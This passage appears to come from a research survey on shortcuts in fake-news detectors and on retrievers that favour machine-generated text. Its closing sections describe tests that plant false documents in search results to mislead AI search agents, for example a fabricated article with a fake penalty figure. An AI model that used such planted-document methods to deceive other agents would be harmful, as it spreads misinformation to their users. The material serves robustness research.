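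Real claims can contain shortcuts too. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on two datasets of naturally occurring claims, a model trained on the claims alone did better than one that also received a second text. The second texts were not proper evidence, so ignoring them did little harm to the model's performance.

### Style reveals origin better than truth

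People write differently when they lie, so fact-checkers had some reason to hope that style would expose falsehoods. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether style can also expose falsehoods written by language models. They used Grover, a model that can both write news and be trained to detect generated news.

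After training on examples, Grover's detector was 95% accurate at telling human-written articles from ones with a single generated sentence added. It was much less accurate at judging whether text was true. In one test, Grover extended CNN articles with answers to questions about them, and people labelled the answers true or false. The detector got 71% right, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of its accuracy came from length, since false answers tended to be longer, and on short answers it got only 62% right.

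In another test, the researchers added and removed the word "not" in New York Times articles. The detector was 53% accurate with two changes per article and 65% accurate with ten. On the CNN answers, a person who could look things up did considerably better than the detector, while a person without outside sources did slightly worse.

Schuster and colleagues also repeated the CNN test with human-written true answers in place of Grover's. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, although the detector was no better at judging truth. A benchmark in which only the false answers are generated would have produced the higher figure. The researchers warned that such a benchmark would be a poor guide once people also used language models for honest writing.

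### False-news detectors and generated true news

Four years later, researchers found the same problem in false-news detectors. In Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, the training data contained both true and false articles by people, but only false ones by ChatGPT.

ChatGPT wrote the false articles as new versions of existing false stories, working from each story's title and description. On a scale of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, they scored about 72%, compared with 1% to 3% for articles produced by a plain request for fake news. The sign of origin evidently survived, because on the larger dataset, which covers celebrity news, ten detectors caught 98% to 100% of the generated false articles but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones.

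To supply the missing group, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors classified only 24% to 58% of these paraphrases as true, compared with 80% to 93% of the human-written true articles. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the gap, because two of the researchers compared 100 pairs from each of two datasets and found the paraphrases about as readable and authentic as the originals.

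A further test supports the idea of a shortcut. The researchers measured features such as punctuation and word length, then trained a simple classifier without those that differed between generated and human-written false news. Its accuracy on generated false news fell from 96% to 87%, while its accuracy on human-written false news rose from 47% to 54%. But accuracy on human-written true news also fell, from 77% to 72%, so some of the discarded features were probably useful.

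The choice of test articles also changes which detector looks best. The table compares two of the ten.

| Articles | DeBERTa-Large | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, true | 92.6% | 87.4% |
| Human-written, false | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Generated, false | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Generated, true | 38.4% | 52.6% |
| Original test set | 88.2% | 86.1% |
| All four groups, weighted equally | 74.6% | 77.4% |

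DeBERTa-Large ranked first among the ten detectors on the original test set, which has no generated true articles and is about half human-written true articles. In a simple average of the published figures for the four groups, it falls to fourth, while ALBERT-Base rises from last to fifth. DeBERTa-Large still beats BERT-Large by about one point on the human-written articles alone. It falls behind BERT-Large in the average because of the generated articles, where DeBERTa-Large relies more heavily on origin.

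### Later evidence on learned shortcuts

These detectors are small models by current standards, but later studies suggest that training on a narrow dataset still produces shortcuts. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to false-news datasets, such as a link between an article's sentiment and its label. The detectors learned to judge truth by sentiment, and their test performance worsened as training continued. Large language models without such training were much more robust, though generally weaker at the task. This fits the theory, since they had not learned from the distorted labels.

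A change of style alone can also mislead trained detectors. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models rewrote false news in the style of reputable outlets. The rewriting lowered the detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%. F1 combines the share of false articles a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

A model may have the information it needs for a shortcut based on origin even if it can't identify generated text when asked. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models on German chat messages, local news and textbook summaries, each with human-written and generated versions. The researchers could tell the versions apart using the models' internal representations, but the models' answers did not reflect the difference. Several models tended to rate the human-written texts as more machine-like than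 the generated ones. Asking a model whether a document is generated is therefore a poor test of whether it could learn to use origin in training.

The same study found that features typical of generated text in one collection were typical of human writing in another. A shortcut learned from one collection could therefore fail or even backfire on another. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) warns that dedicated detectors of generated text may have the same weakness.

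### Matching the training data

One possible remedy, based on the density ratio, is to make each style equally common on both sides for a given meaning. The surface term then disappears, and the model gains nothing by learning it. Su and colleagues moved towards this by adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of true news to the training data. The detectors then accepted 89% to 95% of generated true articles on the celebrity dataset, and caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written false ones. The main comparison covers only these two groups, so it does not show whether the detectors got worse at catching generated false news.

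An earlier dataset, VitaminC, matched the evidence more closely. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), it uses edits to Wikipedia articles to pair nearly identical passages, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. A passage's style is therefore little guide to its label.

Even when documents match in style, a reader can learn a shortcut if the right response is always the same. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 training items for readers, made by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. The target is always the new name, because the aim is to teach readers to follow their documents. A reader trained only on these items would get no practice in rejecting a false document.

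The swaps also leave traces, such as a passage that has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" because the program replaced "Chicago". If a developer mixed these items with unaltered passages that called for a different response, the reader could learn to respond to such oddities. The automatic checks would not catch these errors because they check for things like whether the new name is present and the old one gone. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that some swaps are implausible.

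### MIST and SCOPE

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, designed a test and a training method that reward a model for rejecting misleading text without ignoring everything else. The test, MIST, has 1,000 questions, each in four versions:

- the question alone
- the question with text that points to a plausible wrong answer
- the question with text that points to the right answer
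- the question with related text that doesn't help answer it

Annotators gave the misleading and correct texts the same style, type of source and level of confidence, so a model can't use those features to identify the correct text and has to rely on what the text says. The main measure is the rate of wrong flips, the share of questions a model gets right without added text but wrong with the misleading text. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 10.5%. It was 25.5% when the misleading text was presented as a retrieved document and zero when presented as the user's belief, though the questions in these groups also differed.

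The training method, SCOPE, uses questions that do not appear in the test. It looks for ones the model can answer correctly but gets wrong after reading misleading text, and collects a right response y⁺ and the model's own wrong response y⁻. Training then teaches the model to prefer y⁺ in all four versions, with equal weight on each. For a prompt z, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and

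Δ = β × {log [p(y⁺ | z) / p₀(y⁺ | z)] − log [p(y⁻ | z) / p₀(y⁻ | z)]}.

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability before training, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the right response gains probability relative to the wrong one. The method is direct preference optimisation, which already existed, and only the choice of training pairs is new.

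The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The middle columns are accuracy.

| Method | No added text | Misleading text | Correct text | Irrelevant text | Wrong flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Misleading versions only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| Unmatched pairs | 92.4% | 72.7% | 97.7% | 92.8% | 23.6% |
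| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |

SCOPE cut the rate of wrong flips from 35.0% to 16.3% without lowering accuracy on the other versions. With unmatched or random pairs, the rate fell only to 23.6%, and accuracy with misleading text was 8 points lower than with SCOPE. Matching therefore accounts for a substantial part of the gain, though each result comes from a single training run.

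A warning in the prompt, without any training, worked nearly as well as SCOPE against misleading text. SCOPE's rate of wrong flips was 2 points lower, a difference too small to be sure of. Its clearer advantage is that the model didn't start rejecting too much correct text. On Llama 3.2 3B, training on the misleading versions alone cut accuracy with correct text from 78.5% to 56.4%, so the model often rejected text it should have used. SCOPE raised that accuracy slightly, to 80.0%, and lowered wrong flips from 31.5% to 20.6%.

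SCOPE looks for questions the model can answer by itself, so the model could satisfy most of the training pairs by ignoring the added text. In the test, both models still did better with correct text than without it, so they had not learned to ignore the text entirely. But people often use retrieval for facts the model does not know, where it can't check a document against its own answer. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the method helps in such cases.

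MIST also tests misleading text in general, and people wrote its added texts, so its results provide little evidence about signs of origin. To apply the same principle to origin, a developer would need human-written and generated versions of both true and false passages on each question. Training on all four types would not reward the reader model for treating generated text as false.

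## Why some retrievers rank generated text higher

Source bias is the tendency of some retrievers to rank generated text higher than human-written text. Researchers first attributed it to how predictable generated text is. Two studies from 2026 instead attribute it to the data that retrievers are trained on, but they reach different conclusions about which data cause it.

### The discovery of source bias

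A fair comparison needs a human-written and a generated version of the same passage. Dai, Zhou and colleagues made such pairs from two existing collections in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of research papers and 300 scientific claims to look up in them. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 questions. Llama 2 rewrote every passage in both collections, and ChatGPT also rewrote the SciFact abstracts. The models didn't see the claims or questions, so they couldn't tailor the passages to them.

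The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs of original and rewritten passages from each collection without knowing which was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. The retrievers also did about as well searching only the rewrites as searching only the originals. ANCE, a neural retriever, put a relevant passage first for 38.7% of the SciFact queries when searching the originals and 41.0% when searching the rewrites.

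The difference appeared when both versions were in one collection. ANCE then put a relevant human-written passage first for 15.3% of the queries and a relevant rewrite first for 24.7%. With H and G for these two figures, Dai and colleagues calculate the relative difference as

(H − G) / [(H + G) / 2] × 100%,

which is −9.4/20.0, or −47%. It can run from −200% to 200%, and negative values mean that the retriever favours generated text. The table gives it for the top-ranked passage, with Llama 2's rewrites.

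| Retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches words) | +25.6% | +70.5% |
| BM25 (matches words) | +23.9% | +16.5% |
| ANCE | −47.0% | −26.9% |
| BERM | −37.0% | −51.8% |
| TAS-B | −45.3% | −7.1% |
| Contriever | −25.5% | −22.6% |

TF-IDF and BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the query, and may favour human-written text because people also wrote the queries. This preference does not always hold, though. When ChatGPT rewrote the passages, BM25 ranked the original and the rewrite first equally often. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of such retrievers as varied.

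The effect was at least as strong in rerankers. When a reranker called monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, it put a relevant rewrite first twice as often as a relevant original (39.7% against 19.7%). But in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that rated passages for relevance gave rewrites no higher ratings than the human-written originals.

### Cocktail and the NDSR score

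Dai and colleagues later built Cocktail, a benchmark of 16 datasets that places human-written passages and generated rewrites in the same collections. Huang and colleagues, whose theory of contrastive training appears in the previous section, used 14 of these datasets. The 14 cover web search, medicine, finance, fact-checking and other tasks, and their collections range from 3,633 to 542,203 passages.

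To measure a retriever's preference, they used a score called NDSR, which gives the share of the top k places held by one source and counts higher places more. A passage at rank i has the weight

wᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + i).

The NDSR of a source is the total weight of its passages in the top k, divided by the total weight of all k places. ΔNDSR is the NDSR of human-written text minus that of generated text, and runs from −1 (all generated) to 1 (all human-written).

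Suppose generated passages hold ranks 1, 3 and 5, and human-written ones hold ranks 2 and 4. The weights for ranks 1 to 5 are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, which add up to 2.949. The generated passages have a combined weight of 1.887, or 0.64 of the total, and the human-written ones have 1.062, or 0.36. Subtracting the generated share from the human-written share gives about −0.28.

A retriever would produce this order if it always ranked the rewrite of each passage directly above the original. If the two versions stayed adjacent but the rewrite came first only two times in three, the average would be negative, with a magnitude slightly below 0.1. Small values of ΔNDSR can therefore reflect a fairly regular preference. The score doesn't take relevance into account, so it doesn't measure how good the results are.

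### The case for predictable text

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers find generated text easier to match because it is more focused and more predictable (lower in perplexity). Most of these retrievers start out as language models such as BERT, which learn by predicting hidden words. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to show that predictability causes the higher scores.

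In one experiment, Llama 2 rewrote passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored higher. Across temperatures, the correlation between average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets tested. People judged 20 pairs at each setting and found the versions equally relevant in at least 95% of cases.

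Slight changes in meaning could still have affected the scores, so Wang and colleagues also estimated perplexity's effect on the scores with instrumental variables, a method from economics. With two sources, this amounts to dividing the average difference in score between rewrites and originals by the average difference in perplexity. For example, rewriting biomedical passages lowered the perplexity measure by 0.41. The estimated effect for TAS-B was −0.34 per unit, so the lower perplexity would account for a rise of about 0.14 in the score.

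This calculation assumes that a passage's source affects its score only through perplexity. If a retriever favours rewrites because they are shorter or have more standard wording, the calculation still attributes the whole difference to perplexity. The estimates also varied more than the theory suggests. Of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, ten had a statistically significant negative effect, and two had a positive effect that was not significant.

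Their mathematical argument is about how training adjusts an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a passage. Let L₁ be the loss for predicting hidden words, L₂ the loss for retrieval, and d the embedding of a passage that matches the query. Under certain assumptions,

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d,

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. A small change to the passage that makes its words easier to predict then also raises its retrieval score. If a rewrite differs from the original mainly in being more predictable, it ranks higher.

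The theory assumes that the averaged embeddings of a query and its matching passage point in exactly the same direction. It also assumes that training for retrieval preserves the relation between embeddings and words that the model learned earlier. Real retrievers meet these conditions only roughly. In support of the theory, Wang and colleagues show that retrievers that predicted words better also tended to rank documents better, although Contriever was an exception.

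According to the theory, source bias is inherent in retrievers built on language models. If so, these retrievers should show it even before they are trained on relevance labels. The study couldn't test this because its retrievers had already been trained on such labels.

### Retrievers with and without relevance training

Huang and colleagues compared 13 neural retrievers with different training. Five had learned mainly from relevance labels, in which people mark passages that answer a query. The usual source is MS MARCO, a large set of search queries and passages. Five others were general-purpose embedding models, trained on a mixture of tasks, and three had trained without labels. Contriever, for instance, learned to match pieces cut from the same text. (The Contriever in the table above had additional training on MS MARCO.)

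The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured generated text on all 14 datasets. Their average ΔNDSR for the top five places was between −0.099 and −0.115, where negative values indicate a preference for generated text. Results for the other two groups were mixed. SimCSE, which was trained without labels, favoured human-written text on 13 datasets, and BCE, a general-purpose model, reached +0.642 on one. Neural retrievers therefore do not inherently prefer generated text. But GTE, another general-purpose model, favoured it on 13 datasets, possibly because its training data included relevance labels.

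Retrievers from different groups differ in more than their labels, so Huang and colleagues trained the three unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO and measured each one before and after training. These are the ΔNDSR values on MS MARCO itself.

| Retriever | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.280 | +0.012 |
| E5 | +0.094 | −0.044 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 | −0.053 |

On this dataset, Contriever lost nearly all of its preference for human-written text but did not come to favour generated text. Across all three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 scores moved towards generated text. In the other eight, the retriever already favoured generated text before training, and training weakened that preference without reversing it. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers towards a mild preference for generated text, even when they start with a stronger one.

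Length may account for much of the size of this effect. Cocktail's rewrites are up to 19% shorter than the originals on average, and neural retrievers tend to favour short passages. Huang and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, write versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the originals. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured generated text in 64 of 70 cases, but their average preference shrank by slightly more than half, from about −0.105 to −0.047. The change of model and prompt may also have contributed to this drop.

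Other evidence supports the idea that relevance labels teach retrievers preferences unrelated to the query. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of three retrievers. The classifiers could predict from a passage's embedding, without any query, whether it was the kind of passage that people label as relevant. Such passages tend to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. The retrievers were worse at finding relevant documents of other kinds, such as fragments and highly technical texts. The study did not compare human-written and generated text, but language models often produce similar summaries when asked for a passage.

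### Changing the non-matching passages

According to the density-ratio argument in the previous section, a retriever should learn a style only if that style separates matching passages from non-matching ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different sets of non-matching passages. The last column shows NDCG, which measures ranking quality and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top.

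| Non-matching passages in training | Average ΔNDSR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Matching passages for other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus one hard negative per query | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Hard negatives only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

In the first row, people had marked every training passage as relevant to some query, so the positives and negatives had much the same style. On average, that retriever preferred generated text only slightly. The hard negatives came from the whole collection, which included less polished text, and the retriever trained with them had a preference more than four times as strong.

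Hard negatives also make training more difficult, which might itself have caused the change. A further experiment tested this with hard negatives drawn only from passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries. The average was again −0.023, so the bias depends on where the hard negatives come from, not just on using them.

Huang and colleagues found the effect again when they repeated the three main experiments with different random starting points. This time they averaged the size of the preference on each dataset, ignoring its direction, so opposite preferences could not cancel out. The average was 0.041 to 0.053 for the first kind of training and 0.085 to 0.100 for the other two. Matching the style of the passages therefore cut the preference roughly in half, a smaller reduction than in the table. The second and third rows barely differed on this measure.

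### Training on different collections

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also followed retrievers through training. They started with four retrievers trained without relevance labels, including two versions of AugTriever, which learned from automatically created queries. They then trained these on MS MARCO, on the human-written passages of the dataset used for the test, or on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages. The table shows the relative difference for the top-ranked passage, and negative values again mean that the retriever favoured generated text.

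| Retriever and test dataset | Before | MS MARCO | Human-written passages | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9% | −25.5% | −16.5% | −57.1% |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2% | −37.7% | −10.0% | −16.7% |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3% | −75.9% | +17.1% | −24.5% |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4% | −71.4% | −10.2% | −54.8% |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7% | −22.6% | +96.4% | −49.7% |
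| E5, NQ320K | +51.0% | −17.2% | +43.7% | −5.7% |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6% | +7.4% | +46.4% | +16.1% |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3% | −5.3% | +32.6% | −3.6% |

Like Huang and colleagues, Xion and Nejdl found no uniform preference before relevance training. After training on MS MARCO, seven of their eight results favoured generated text. They describe this as a consistent shift, but three of the eight results moved towards human-written text, including both AugTriever results on NQ320K. In both studies, the retrievers mostly preferred generated text after training, whatever their preference had been before.

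Some of these retrievers also became much worse at their task after training on MS MARCO. AugTriever TQGen+ ranked a relevant passage, original or rewritten, first for 46% of the SciFact queries before this training and for fewer than 10% afterwards. Its relative difference of −75.9% is based on about 29 queries, 20 with a rewrite first and nine with an original. The results for Contriever are more reliable because it remained a good retriever.

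After training on human-written passages from NQ320K, all four retrievers preferred human-written text, though E5's preference had been slightly stronger before training. Training on human-written passages from SciFact had no consistent effect. When the retrievers were trained on the generated rewrites instead, seven of the eight results favoured generated text. A company that trains a retriever on generated documents could therefore make it prefer such documents.

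The NQ320K result conflicts with one from Huang and colleagues. They tested DPR, a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the dataset that NQ320K comes from. DPR favoured generated text on all 14 Cocktail datasets, with an average ΔNDSR of −0.263. They take this as a sign that relevance training generally causes source bias, but the NQ320K results suggest that training on the same kind of data can have the opposite effect.

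Several differences between the studies may help explain why their results conflict. Xion and Nejdl trained and tested on the same collection, so their retrievers may have learned the wording of its human-written passages. Contriever's result reversed from +96.4% to −49.7% when it was trained on the rewrites instead, which fits this explanation. But DPR also favoured generated text on the Natural Questions part of Cocktail (−0.106), so familiarity with the collection isn't enough to explain the conflict. The studies may also have used different kinds of non-matching passages. Huang and colleagues did not test DPR before its relevance training either, so they can't show that this training created its preference. Someone could settle the matter by training one retriever on Natural Questions with different non-matching passages and testing it on both benchmarks before and after.

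### What is left of the perplexity explanation

Both 2026 studies looked for a link between perplexity and a retriever's scores. Huang and colleagues used about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, and adjusted the scores to make them comparable across queries. For the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, the correlations were between −0.033 and −0.021. They are negative, as Wang and colleagues predicted, but perplexity accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores.

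This doesn't contradict their correlations of below −0.8, which compare averages for a few temperature settings. Averaging removes most of the differences between documents, so even a tiny effect can produce a strong correlation. The scores of individual documents presumably vary mostly with how well each one fits the query. When two documents have the same content, a tiny bonus for predictable text could still determine which ranks higher.

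Xion and Nejdl tested such pairs. They reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to that retriever. If perplexity explained the ranking, the more predictable version should usually have scored higher. It did so in close to half of the pairs, as it would by chance, and in only 42.2% for Contriever on SciFact before relevance training. After training on MS MARCO, when Contriever favoured generated text, the figure was still only 46.1%. The measurements may be imprecise because the word-predicting layer had not been trained together with the altered retriever, but they do not support the theory.

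The retrievers without relevance training are a larger problem for the theory, because they also come from language models, yet one of them, SimCSE, strongly favoured human-written text. Perplexity is unlikely to be the sole cause of source bias. It may still contribute in some retrievers, or it may only accompany other features that matter more.

The evidence for relevance training is stronger, because the experiments changed the training and measured the result. Perplexity may still be one of several features that a retriever learns to associate with relevance. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor, not the only cause, since changing the non-matching passages can alter their difficulty and topics as well as their style.

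### Reducing source bias

Dai and colleagues added a penalty during training. For each query, they gave the retriever both versions of a relevant passage and added

max(0, score of the rewrite − score of the original)

to the loss, multiplied by a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the rewrite scores higher. Nothing discourages the opposite preference, and with a strong enough penalty the retrievers came to favour human-written text. Their accuracy on human-written collections did not suffer.

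Wang and colleagues instead corrected the scores of retrievers that were already trained. Their method, CDC, estimates the effect of perplexity from 128 examples and subtracts it from each document's score. Higher perplexity usually lowers a document's score, so the correction tends to help high-perplexity documents most. An estimate from one collection can be badly wrong for another. On scientific articles, BERT's relative difference went from −2.9%, almost no preference, to +29.2%, a strong preference for human-written text. On biomedical articles, its NDCG fell from 53.7 to 45.9, although most other retrievers lost less than two points.

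Huang and colleagues corrected the embeddings. They took 1,100 passages from other datasets and measured how each embedding changed from the original to the rewrite. The average change gives a direction n of length 1, and they removed the part of every passage embedding v that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · n) n.

If v were (0.6, 0.8) and n were (1, 0), the corrected embedding would be (0, 0.8). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so removing one direction keeps most of the information. The table compares this method with CDC, using the average size of ΔNDSR on five datasets.

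| Retriever | Original | Direction removed | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.093 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| coCondenser | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.091 |
| DRAGON | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| RetroMAE | 0.123 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| TAS-B | 0.150 | 0.098 | 0.099 |

Removing the direction worked far better for ANCE and somewhat better for coCondenser, while the other three results were nearly identical. The method also worked when Qwen3-32B had written the passages, which suggests that different language models leave similar traces in the embeddings. But it usually left around half of the bias or more, and one rewrite shifted its passage's embedding slightly against the average direction. Huang and colleagues report how the correction changed the retrievers' preferences but not how it changed their accuracy.

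Whether to remove the bias depends on the purpose of the system. Wang and colleagues note that generated rewrites may be clearer and more pleasant to read, so a search engine's users may not object to them. Professional writers have more reason to object if a rewrite of their work ranks above the original.

### Benchmarks that mix human-written and generated documents

In a mixed collection, a document's rank may depend on whether a person or a language model wrote it. On SciFact, when the top-ranked passage was relevant, it was generated in 62% of cases with ANCE and 44% with BM25. Suppose the same held in a benchmark where human-written documents support the right answers and generated documents support wrong ones. A reader model given only the top document would get the wrong answer more often with ANCE. The system with ANCE could then score lower even if both retrievers were equally good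 at judging relevance.

The advantage reverses if the generated documents contain the right answers. Many benchmark makers generate a few documents for the test and add them to an existing human-written collection. A retriever that ranks generated text higher would find those documents more easily, while one like BCE might miss them. The order of retrievers in the results could therefore depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the documents that contain the answers.

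Human-written and generated passages do not compete when a collection contains only one kind. When Dai and colleagues tested the neural retrievers on the human-written originals and the generated rewrites separately, the share of queries with a relevant passage ranked first differed by less than four percentage points. Most of the difference in how the retrievers ranked the two kinds of text came from mixing them in one collection.

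The exact figures may not apply to other benchmarks, because the generated passages in all of these experiments are rewrites of human-written ones. According to Dai and colleagues, the models typically changed only part of the vocabulary and kept the core content. A document written from scratch has no human original to supply its facts and details. Its prompt often includes the question or the answer, so the document may repeat the question's wording, as many of the passages tested by Tan and colleagues did. Even a retriever with no source bias could then rank it highly, because it fits the query unusually well. The total advantage of such documents may be larger than in these experiments, or smaller if the model leaves out details that a query asks for.

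The size of the bias also depends on which model writes the text. Wang and colleagues tested six retrievers on SciFact abstracts rewritten by different models. The average relative difference in NDCG for the top three places was −13.6% with Llama 2's rewrites and −4.4% with GPT-4's. The bias also depends on the retriever. The 13 retrievers that Huang and colleagues tested are small models published between 2020 and 2024, and Wang and colleagues left retrievers built on models that write text, rather than on models like BERT, for future work. A benchmark maker who uses newer models to write or retrieve documents would need to measure the preference again.

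## Tests with planted documents and invented websites

A search agent chooses its own queries, reads some of the results and may search again, so researchers have to simulate the search rather than give it a fixed set of passages. Some add generated documents to real results, and others generate everything the agent can find. In several of these tests, one false document changed many of the agents' answers. Researchers can use such tests to show that a failure occurs and what makes it more likely, but not to measure how often it happens on the live web.

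### The case for simulation

Researchers simulate search mainly to control the test conditions. Pages and rankings on the live web keep changing, and nobody has labelled all the false pages. In a simulation, researchers know the right answer and can repeat a search with and without a particular document. *DeepStress* notes that failures caused by poor evidence are otherwise hard to reproduce.

A test on the real web could also do harm, because other people would find the false pages. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* by adding their false documents only to the agents' search results rather than publishing them online.

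Simulated tests, like SeedRG's questions, can be renewed. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) designed *The SMeL Test* as a generator for this reason. Generated pages can also make training cheaper. *SearchGym* (2026) trains search agents on about 3,600 generated pages in the style of Wikipedia, each with its own address. It keeps only questions whose chain of facts an agent can find by searching, so that missing pages don't interfere with learning to reason.

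### The Synthetic Web

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 write four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They made 43% of the sites unreliable on purpose. An agent can run searches, which return ten results each, and open any article. Shah and Ozgur dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

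One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles on different sites give the right figure, $2.5 million. In the second version of the test, all the accurate articles remain available, but the first search also returns a planted article as the top result. It gives the penalty as $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist and dismisses the $2.5 million figure as a common mistake.

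| | Correct without planted article | Correct with planted article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 made barely more tool calls when it encountered the false article, averaging 6.6 instead of 6.5. In some runs it also opened accurate articles but still gave the false figure.

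The human results show, as intended, that the questions were answerable, but the size of the gap between people and models is less certain. People answered each question in both versions, so they may have remembered some answers, although other questions came in between. They also knew that the world was invented and that some articles would be plausible but false. The models' prompt included a similar warning about unreliable sources but didn't describe the world as invented. A score of 93% is impossible with 50 answers, so either that figure or the number of answers is slightly off.

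GPT-5 got a third of the questions wrong even without the planted false article, in worlds that already contained misinformation. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with or without the article, so their results can't show its effect.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top result too much, but they tested the planted article only in that position. The article also answered the question directly and rebutted the correct answer in advance, which could have misled agents from a lower position too.

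The addresses in their worked example all end in ".example", which is reserved for documentation and never belongs to a real website. An agent could infer from this that the world is artificial, but not which article is false, because reliable and unreliable sites share the ending. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that the articles' prose may be more uniform than the web's. Outsiders can't fully check how much more uniform it is, because Shah and Ozgur did not release all the articles, fearing that others would use the method to mass-produce misinformation.

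### A new document for every search

When the agent searches in *DeepStress*, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, responds to the query by writing a one-paragraph document of about 100 words. The researchers set the probability that the document's source looks trustworthy, that the document is relevant and that it is accurate. They ran 12 systems on 400 questions in seven scenarios, or 33,600 runs. One scenario had only good documents, and each of the other six lowered one of the three probabilities to 50% or 0%.

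Systems reacted very differently to sources that looked untrustworthy but were accurate. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, answered 78–80% of questions correctly however the sources looked. With such sources, GPT-5 mini, set to reason at length, reached the limit of 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%. Irrelevant documents affected Search-R1 more, raising its share of wrong answers from 19.5% to 79.2%.

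Accuracy alone would favour an agent that ignores every warning sign, as long as the documents happen to be right. The researchers therefore also give credit for withholding an answer when the evidence is poor. Let ρ be the share of documents that looked trustworthy, multiplied by the share that were relevant and the share that were accurate. A run then scores

- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − ρ if the agent declines to answer or runs out of searches
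- 0 for a wrong answer or one in an invalid format.

If half the documents are accurate and all of them are relevant and look trustworthy, ρ is 0.5 and declining to answer earns half a point. When one of the three properties was absent from every document, GPT-5 mini at high effort was correct in only 27% of runs but scored 0.96. Search-R1 was correct in 35% and scored 0.37, because when it wasn't correct it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. An agent that never answered would score a perfect 1 in these scenarios, so the score needs to be read alongside the results with good documents, where Search-R1 scored 0.80 and GPT-5 mini 0.63.

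When sources looked untrustworthy, the GPT-5 systems more often asked for a particular website or type of source. On the web, this could lead to a better page, but in the simulator's scenario with no trustworthy sources, the next document came from another junk site whatever the agent asked for. Some searches may therefore have run to the limit because of the simulation.

What models already knew also affected the results. Given only inaccurate documents, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while nearly all systems failed on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that models can rarely answer without searching. The researchers conclude that nobody should test search agents on HotpotQA without also measuring what they can answer without searching.

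Three of the researchers' colleagues checked 50 of the documents, with at least two people checking each one. They agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time on trustworthiness and 85.5% on accuracy. Counting each person's judgment separately, they rejected 13 of 69 supposedly accurate documents but accepted only one of 31 supposedly false ones. Either the accurate documents contained some errors or the raters were too strict.

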